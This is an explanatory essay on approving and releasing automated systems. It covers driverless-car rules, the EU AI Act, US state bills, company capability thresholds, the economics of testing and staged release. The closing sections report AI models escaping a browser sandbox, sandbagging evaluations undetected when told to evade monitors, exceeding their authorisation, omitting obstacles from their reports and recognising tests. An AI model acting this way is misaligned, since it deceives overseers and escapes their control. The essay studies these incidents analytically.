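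GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules as saying that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This makes sense because manufacturers who knew that the approval test consisted of the same 20 cut-ins could tune their software to those 20. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, adds that no single validation method is enough.

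Two authorities can look at the same evidence and disagree, but under the 1958 treaty a manufacturer needs approval from only one of them. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the powers that the text gives to approval authorities also apply in countries that receive an approved vehicle. The United Kingdom answered that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. A lenient authority could therefore let a vehicle with a weak safety case into dozens of markets.

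Detailed guidance should make the decisions more consistent, but it will arrive late. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, about two months after the regulation should take effect. The first applicants may have to prepare their safety cases using a draft of the guidance.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a United Kingdom proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply the "competent and careful" driver standard. Under the proposal, one company could compare its car with a model of a good driver, while another could describe good behaviour directly. Either approach can be reasonable, but a car that passes under one might fail under the other.

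Authorities also depend heavily on what manufacturers tell them about their simulators. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises existing ways of judging simulation models because they rely largely on self-reported information and offer few ways to verify it independently. This matters most when a supplier built the model and the carmaker doesn't fully know how it works.

Some countries ask for more specific evidence. Singapore approves a safety case for each set of conditions in which a vehicle will drive and requires simulated scenario tests, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). A company that moved its cars from quiet streets to a motorway would need a new approval, even if the software stayed the same.

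### Why the EU allows more self-parking cars

Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get EU approval for driverless vehicles, but only in small series of at most 1,500 registrations per type per year. In March 2026 the European Commission opened the way to unlimited numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a parking space and back. The car may not exceed 30 km/h while doing so. The registration limit still applies to other driverless types.

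The difference makes sense if risk depends on speed and on the number of vehicles. Suppose a car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It stops in about 10 metres from 30 km/h and in about 23 metres from 50 km/h. If it hits a pedestrian without braking, it has 2.8 times as much energy at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h.

The risk that remains at deployment grows with the number of vehicles. A fault that injures somebody once in 1,000 vehicle-years would cause 1.5 injuries a year in a fleet of 1,500 cars and 500 a year in a fleet of 500,000. Limiting fleet size therefore restricts the total harm from an undetected fault, while limiting speed makes each failure less severe. Relaxing the limit on fleet size is easier to justify if the limit on speed is strict.

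The Commission's own, more practical explanation is that parking systems are ready for large-scale production and that UN rules on steering and braking now cover the cars that use them. But the Commission also added safety requirements because of the setting and the very low speeds.

One requirement for self-parking cars is stricter than the general rules for driverless vehicles. The car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its way. If a child steps out from behind a pillar 2 metres ahead, the car can't avoid a collision at 30 km/h, but under the same assumptions about braking it just about can at 10 km/h. A manufacturer that takes the requirement seriously therefore has to choose a speed well below the maximum wherever somebody could suddenly appear.

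The approval tests place an object in the car's path behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space, among other places. The object represents the smallest person the car can detect, a size the manufacturer specifies. If the manufacturer specifies a child one metre tall, a car could pass every listed test and still fail to detect a crawling toddler. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra scenarios, so a careful examiner could close this gap, but the text does not guarantee it.

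The limit of 1,500 is also a crude measure of exposure. It applies to new registrations each year, so 6,000 cars of one type could be on the road after four years. It also doesn't account for distance driven, and a taxi that works all day may drive several times as far as a private car.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It treats others as high-risk, including systems that select job applicants, judge creditworthiness or assess eligibility for public benefits. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. Many other systems have only transparency duties, or none at all. Driverless cars are mostly outside the Act's direct requirements because the EU regulates them through vehicle law.

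If the retailer served customers in the EU, its refund agent would probably not be high-risk, though customers would have to know that they were dealing with an AI. If the retailer also used the agent to decide who is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that function would be high-risk. The classification doesn't depend on how much money is at stake, so an agent that can lose $10 million a month gets less legal scrutiny than one that refuses credit for a $300 bicycle.

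Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce its risks before putting it on the market, and test it against measures and thresholds that the provider set in advance. The provider must also document the data and design, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is suitably accurate and resistant to attack. The Act does not say how many tests are enough or what error rate is acceptable. Providers have the same general duties whether a system screens 50 job applicants a year or five million.

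For most of the listed uses, the provider then checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems need an independent assessor, and so do many products that already needed one under other laws. A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment unless the provider described the change in the first assessment. The FDA's plans for medical devices work in much the same way.

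Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. As in Canada, a company that underestimates its system's risk can therefore avoid the full check.

These duties were originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A company that releases a hiring system today therefore does not yet have to complete the Act's conformity assessment.

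Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce any risks found, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

Computing power is a practical trigger because it is easy to count before anyone has tested the model, but it is a poor measure of danger. Developers can get more ability from the same amount of training than they could a few years ago, and a small model with access to a payment system can do more harm than a large one that only writes poems. The EU can also designate a model below the threshold, which brings it under the same requirements.

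### Illinois and California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises the risk assessment and the role of any outside evaluators. They don't need permission to release the model, but the state can seek a civil penalty if they break their own framework.

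This gives a company a reason to promise less. A promise to test every model for 200 hours is much easier to enforce than a promise to test models "appropriately". Illinois's SB 315 addresses checking more directly, through audits. An audit can establish facts that the public cannot, such as whether a company ran the tests it described. But if auditors measure a company against its own framework, a vague framework will be easy to satisfy, so the audit needs some standard that the company did not write.

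Two California bills deal with auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state license private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Supporters hoped that private bodies could keep up with the technology better than an agency could. However, developers might choose whichever body gave certificates most easily, and an injured person could then find it harder to win in court.

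The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not have required anyone to commission an audit. A register makes it easier to see who audits whom, but it doesn't show that the auditors do good work.

### Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

The two companies' policies instead base their requirements on the dangerous things a model can do. Each company promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, for example when it could give a beginner substantial help in making a known biological weapon.

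OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It works roughly as follows:

1. The company runs automated tests on a new model. If the results pass a warning level, it either investigates further, for example with expert testers, or treats the model as having reached the threshold.
2. A model at the "High" threshold could make an existing route to severe harm easier. It needs adequate safeguards before release.
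3. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open a new route to severe harm. It needs safeguards during development too.
4. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision to OpenAI's leaders, who may overrule it.

This is usefully proportionate, because companies use the results of less intensive tests to decide where to run more intensive ones. But it depends on the less intensive tests detecting the danger, and it covers only severe harms of the kinds on the list. The sycophantic update of April 2025 would not have reached any of these thresholds, although it went out to hundreds of millions of people.

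OpenAI also kept the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It promised to disclose any such adjustment publicly and to make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was originally similar but made a firmer promise. If a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, the company would not deploy it and would pause development if necessary. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and protections against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

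In February 2026, Anthropic reorganised the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and weakened its promise to pause. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The case for the change is that a careful company gains little by stopping alone if a less careful one takes its place, and that its safety research might lose influence. But a company is most tempted to skip safeguards in a close race, which is when the new condition releases it from the promise. The revised policy may describe more accurately what Anthropic would do under pressure, but it provides less assurance than the old policy if Anthropic would have kept to the old one.

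Outsiders can verify some of these promises much better than others. Anyone can see whether a roadmap or risk report appeared on time. Researchers can partly test a released model's safeguards by trying to get it to help with a weapon. They usually can't tell whether the company tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities before concluding that it was below a threshold, because only the company has the version without safeguards. They also can't observe how well the company protects the model from theft.

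Anthropic's promise to pause is particularly hard to check now, because an outsider would need to know what its unreleased models can do, how adequate their safeguards are, and how far ahead the company believes it is. OpenAI's outside assessors will not check its safety commitments either.

### Who reviews the rules themselves?

For driving, these regimes check to some extent whether the machine's rules are good, as well as whether the machine works. The UN rules require compliance with traffic law and safe fallback behaviour, and regulators audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios. An examiner could therefore ask why a car pulls over after hitting a person, which was the rule that mattered in the Cruise crash, but would have to think of that question independently because the texts don't include it.

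The parking amendment goes further by setting some of the rules itself. The car must stay below 30 km/h and give way when it leaves a space. But the manufacturer specifies the distance the car keeps from people and objects. One of the tests checks whether the car reacts to an object placed inside that distance. This can show that the car follows the manufacturer's specification, but the specified distance is itself reviewed only if the authority chooses to question it.

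Under the AI Act, the technical file for a high-risk system must explain the main design choices, the assumptions behind them and what the system is meant to optimise. For most listed uses, no outsider has to read the file before launch. Before using a system, public bodies and some lenders and insurers must also review how their use of it could affect people's fundamental rights, but they carry out this review themselves.

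The Act is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written entirely by people, so it probably doesn't cover a simple formula like Robodebt's income averaging. Canada's directive can cover such a formula, and requires peer review above the lowest impact level.

SB 53 and the companies' thresholds address catastrophic risks and place few requirements on a model's everyday instructions. A company could comply with all of them while instructing its model to flatter users or favour the company's products.

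The closest thing to a review of a language model's rules is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Under the code, providers of the riskiest models send the AI Office a report that includes a specification of how they intend the model to behave, for instance which principles it should follow and which take priority. The office can ask questions about the report, but providers don't need its approval of the specification before release, and the code sets no standard for the specification's content.

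## When should testing stop and limited release begin?

Hardly any of these laws and policies settle how much testing is enough, so the company usually has to decide. For losses that it can count in money and bear itself, another test is worth running as long as the expected loss it prevents exceeds its full cost, including the cost of delaying release.

value of a test = chance of the flaw × loss if the flaw gets through × chance that the test catches it

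### The price of one more test

Suppose the retailer wants to replace its refund agent with a new version. It estimates a 10% chance that the new version has a flaw that wrongly pays 500 refunds of $100 each month, and it expects to take two months to notice. The flaw would cost $100,000, so the expected loss is $10,000. A test that catches the flaw 80% of the time is worth at most $8,000. If the retailer had also raised the refund limit, and the wrong refunds were $1,000 each, the same test would be worth up to $80,000. The true value is somewhat lower in both cases, because the retailer has to fix the flaws the test finds and investigate false alarms.

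Delay often costs more than the test itself. If the new version would save $500 a day in staff time, a $1,000 test that takes a week costs $4,500 in total, so it is worth running. If the same test took three weeks, it would cost $11,500, which is too much when refunds are $100 but not when they are $1,000.

Each clean result also makes the next test less valuable. One clean test lowers the chance that the flaw exists from 10% to about 2.2% (0.02/0.92).

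| Test | Chance of the flaw beforehand | Most the test is worth, $100 refunds | Most the test is worth, $1,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 10% | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| **Second** | 2.2% | $1,740 | $17,400 |
| **Third** | 0.44% | $350 | $3,500 |
| **Fourth** | 0.09% | $70 | $710 |

At $4,500 per test, the retailer should stop after one test if the refunds are $100 and after two if they are $1,000. The table assumes that each test has an 80% chance of catching the flaw, even if earlier tests missed it. But the same test would probably miss it again, so the second test should be a different kind, such as a review by someone who hasn't seen the first.

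The 10% is the least certain number, but the retailer doesn't need an exact figure. A $4,500 test pays for itself if the chance of the flaw is above about 5.6%, and managers can judge whether it is likely to be higher than that by looking at how many past updates had serious faults.

### Where the rule fails

A company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a firm worth $50 million releases software that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected loss to everyone is $100,000, but the expected loss to the firm is only $500. A reliable test that costs $20,000 would therefore be worth the money to the public but not to the firm. Nobody can measure such a small chance before release, and if the estimate is ten times too low, so is the calculated value of the test.

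The rule also measures delays and deaths on the same scale, even though a death in a crash is permanent. A retailer that overpays can correct its agent and carry on, and a company that waits a month can still release afterwards.

Finally, the rule adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. It would let a taxi company accept an injury to a pedestrian in exchange for cheaper rides, even though the pedestrian doesn't benefit from those rides and never agreed to the risk. For harms like this, it makes more sense to set a limit that no saving can override and use the calculation only to choose between options within that limit.

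### The case for releasing driverless cars sooner

Delaying release can also lead to deaths. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). It summarises *The Enemy of Good*, a study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

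Their model estimates road deaths over several decades from assumptions about how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve and how much people drive. They ran it for 500 possible futures, including these two:

| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cars go on sale** | 2020 | 2040 |
| **Cars are about 90% safer than today's drivers** | By 2035 | From the start |
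| **Cars drive 80% of all miles** | 2060 | 2070 |
| **Lives saved by 2070** | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting led to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. It did not save more lives in the long term in any of the 500 futures. At best, waiting had similar results to releasing the cars earlier, and only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

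Much of the difference comes from how slowly people replace their cars. Under the early policy, the cars become nearly perfect only five years before the strict policy's first cars go on sale, but buyers can start switching to them 20 years sooner. Slow replacement also means that few people use the cars while they are only slightly better than human drivers, and that the benefits arrive late. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives the study's estimates as thousands of deaths avoided over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

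### Objections to the RAND estimate

The estimate depends heavily on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves expected them to learn mainly by driving more miles on public roads. If developers can learn nearly as much from simulation and a few thousand closely watched taxis, selling the cars to everyone adds less. Software can also get worse, as Waymo's did when an update made its cars pass school buses. RAND itself calls the forces behind these projections "deeply uncertain" in *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool that lets readers try other assumptions.

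A regulator also couldn't tell when a car had become 10% safer. Kalra had earlier calculated with Paddock that a developer would need about 11 billion miles of driving to demonstrate a 20% reduction in deaths. A policy of allowing cars that are 10% safer could therefore allow some that are 10% more dangerous. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure a car's safety before wide use. The study shows only what early release could achieve if the cars are in fact slightly safer.

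Early release could also damage public trust. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all, and she thought the best time for release was probably somewhere between the two policies. Suppose early release carried some risk of a scandal that ended driverless cars before they had saved anyone, while waiting carried none. Based on the totals in the table, early release would still save more lives on average if that risk were below about 47%. Critics of early release would have to show that the risk is higher than that, which is a fairly high bar, though less optimistic assumptions about improvement would lower it.

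The last objection is that a buyer chooses to ride in a car that drives only slightly better than a human, but a cyclist next to it has not chosen to share the road with it. Saving more lives in total is a strong reason to accept some risk to bystanders, but it does not settle how much risk a company may impose on them while it learns.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said that neither he nor his companies had influenced the report.

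### Approving cars in stages, as with drugs

A regulator can approve an autonomous car in stages, rather than either banning it or allowing its sale to everyone. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a system modelled on drug approval. They argue that in both fields, developers don't fully know when or why a new product works, and conditions of use keep changing.

The regulator would approve a combination of hardware, software and stated assumptions about where the vehicle will drive. A delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots would be one case. The same truck, sent to any address in a city, would be a new case even if its software were identical. Each combination would go through three phases:

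1. **Early phase.** Developers use simulation and closed tracks to find the conditions in which the vehicle works and those in which it begins to fail.
2. **Transitional phase.** The vehicle drives in real settings under close observation, first in ideal conditions and then in harder ones. Developers plan its trips so that it meets particular situations. London and Danks consider a record of two million miles without an accident relatively uninformative if nobody knows what the vehicle encountered.
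3. **Confirmatory phase.** Developers measure how reliable the vehicle is in uncontrolled conditions. Trained engineers supervise it at first and log every time they intervene.

The regulator would then allow the vehicle only in settings where it had met the benchmarks. The regulator could demand all the test data, keep monitoring the vehicle after approval, and order changes.

London and Danks accept that this amounts to testing on the public. Unlike patients in a drug trial, other drivers cannot give informed consent. London and Danks reply that some learning on real roads is unavoidable, and that a regulator with the power to halt the experiment protects people better than the present system. That is a good argument for such a regulator, but the regulator would limit the harm to bystanders without giving them a choice.

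The proposal would also slow development, and London and Danks worry that the industry might gain too much influence over the regulator. The comparison with drugs is weakest for updates. The chemical in a pill stays the same, but a car's software may change every few weeks, and the proposal requires a new evaluation after every change. Without a quick route for small changes, developers might have to leave cars with a known fault on the road while they wait for permission to fix it.

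### Silent trials

A company can learn from real use before its machine affects anyone. In a silent trial, the new system receives live cases and records what it would do, while a person or the existing system makes the decisions. The retailer could run its new agent this way for two weeks while employees handled the refunds. Unlike a replay of last year's conversations, the trial would include the false claims that followed the forum post.

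The drawback is that nobody reacts to decisions that never take effect. If the agent would have paid a false claim but an employee refuses it, the fraudster doesn't come back with ten more. With cars, as with replayed traffic, the comparison stops being valid once the software would have braked and the human driver did not.

OpenAI's replay of past conversations with an unreleased model is similar, since no user sees the new answers. Before deploying GPT-5.5 as a programming agent, OpenAI replayed its employees' sessions this way and found that the model misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The company says such results have influenced its deployment decisions.

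### Limited release, with conditions set beforehand

After a silent trial, the retailer can limit how many customers the agent serves, cap how much it may pay, and watch the results closely. The flaw in the earlier example affects 1% of requests, so employees who carefully check the first 500 decisions have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one wrong payment.

Suppose this takes three days. The flaw then costs about $5,000 instead of $100,000, the expected loss is $500, and another test before release is worth at most $400 instead of $8,000. If only one customer in ten gets the new version, the test is worth at most $40. Close monitoring of a small release can therefore replace some testing, as long as early failures are cheap and reversible. It cannot replace tests for failures that kill people, because even one such failure may be unacceptable.

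The retailer should write down in advance what would make it widen or end the release:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Widen if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent trial** | Recommend decisions to employees | At most 3 of 1,000 checked decisions are wrong payments | More than 10 of 1,000 are |
| **10% of customers** | Pay up to $50 | At most 3 of 1,000 checked decisions are wrong payments | It exceeds its limit, or wrongly pays $500 in a day |
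| **All customers** | Pay up to $200 | Not applicable | It exceeds its limit, or wrongly pays $5,000 in a day |

If a result falls between the two conditions, the stage continues while engineers investigate. An agent that wrongly pays one request in 1,000 would meet the condition for widening the release about 98% of the time, compared with about 1% for an agent with the flaw.

Without written conditions, withdrawing the agent becomes harder as the release grows. By the time it serves every customer, the retailer may have moved its refund staff to other jobs, and managers will have good reasons to explain away a week of bad results.

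### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of such a process. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that the company applies to each new release. Some of them measure how the car drives:

- how many collisions per million miles Waymo predicts at each level of severity, compared with human drivers
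- how well the car avoids collisions that others provoke, compared with a reference such as a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger
- how often it stops or gets stranded in other people's way

Other criteria concern the work behind the release, for instance whether engineers have completed the hazard analyses and dealt with every relevant bug.

A safety board approves the targets before the evaluation begins. The specialist responsible for each method writes a report on the release. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation based on these reports, and the board decides.

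The board also decides how the release should happen. It can exclude conditions the car handles less reliably, such as dense fog, and set a schedule for introducing the software across the fleet. It sets a maximum mileage and divides it between cities. Suppose Waymo predicted one serious crash every 10 million miles, but the true rate could be three times as high. The expected number of serious crashes would be at most 0.3 with a limit of one million miles, but up to 15 with a limit of 50 million.

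No formula combines the twelve results. According to Favarò and colleagues, one failed measure seldom blocks a release, although single events have done so in the past. This flexibility is reasonable because the criteria have no common unit, but it also lets the board talk itself into a release. Waymo does not publish its numerical targets in the guidelines, and the people who review and approve a release all work for the company. Outsiders can therefore see how Waymo says it makes decisions, but they cannot check whether a particular release met its targets.

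After release, Waymo compares the cars' performance with the predictions the board relied on. It monitors the first stage more closely, and can suspend some or all of the service if it finds a new danger. It also uses the results when evaluating later releases.

Monitoring found the school-bus fault, but the first known case came a month after the release date. A gradual rollout limits the harm only if the fault appears before the rollout is complete. The company may therefore need to keep the release small until the cars have encountered enough rare situations, even if everything else looks good.

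### GPT-6 Astra: a limit on function

In September 2026, OpenAI twice changed a release because of test results. The first case involved GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer.

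On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later.

This is staged release by function. Most users get help with documents and programming, while only a few people get the abilities that could do the most damage. But the safeguards can interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

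The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Further layers of protection have to deal with the rest of the requests to Astra. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than Sol's. When researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had not shown that Astra does this without being told to, but the finding makes good test results harder to trust.

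### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release withdrawn

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model kept to what it was authorised to do and how it described its work to users.

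OpenAI gave up a whole product during intense competition with Anthropic, which is better evidence that tests matter than the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra are. But it did so two months after its agents had attacked another company, when a further incident would have been especially damaging, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would make the same choice under less scrutiny.

Since then, OpenAI has released several more models at the Critical level. On 27 October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported the release of a smaller model, with Astra's protections, at about a tenth of Astra's price per token (a chunk of text). Similar abilities were available in a much cheaper model eight weeks after OpenAI first assigned a model to this level. A limit on access achieves little unless it also covers every later model with the same ability.

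GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, together with a lighter version called Sol. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cyber requests for both models. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this makes them less useful than GPT-6 Astra, even for permitted security work. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the version for ordinary ChatGPT conversations went to paying customers first, with no date for free users. Releasing to paying customers first limits the number of users, but it may just be a way to sell subscriptions. It works as a safety stage only if someone has decided which results would stop the release from widening.

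OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports that in tests both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. At first, they also resisted attempts to bypass their rules less well, and OpenAI adjusted when they refuse requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that if models recognise tests more often, an unchanged score probably means that safety has got worse.

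OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported on its work, yet released GPT-6.2 Astra with a weakness in the same area. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, and OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions. But OpenAI did not state a pass mark when it explained why it withheld GPT-6.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had failed.
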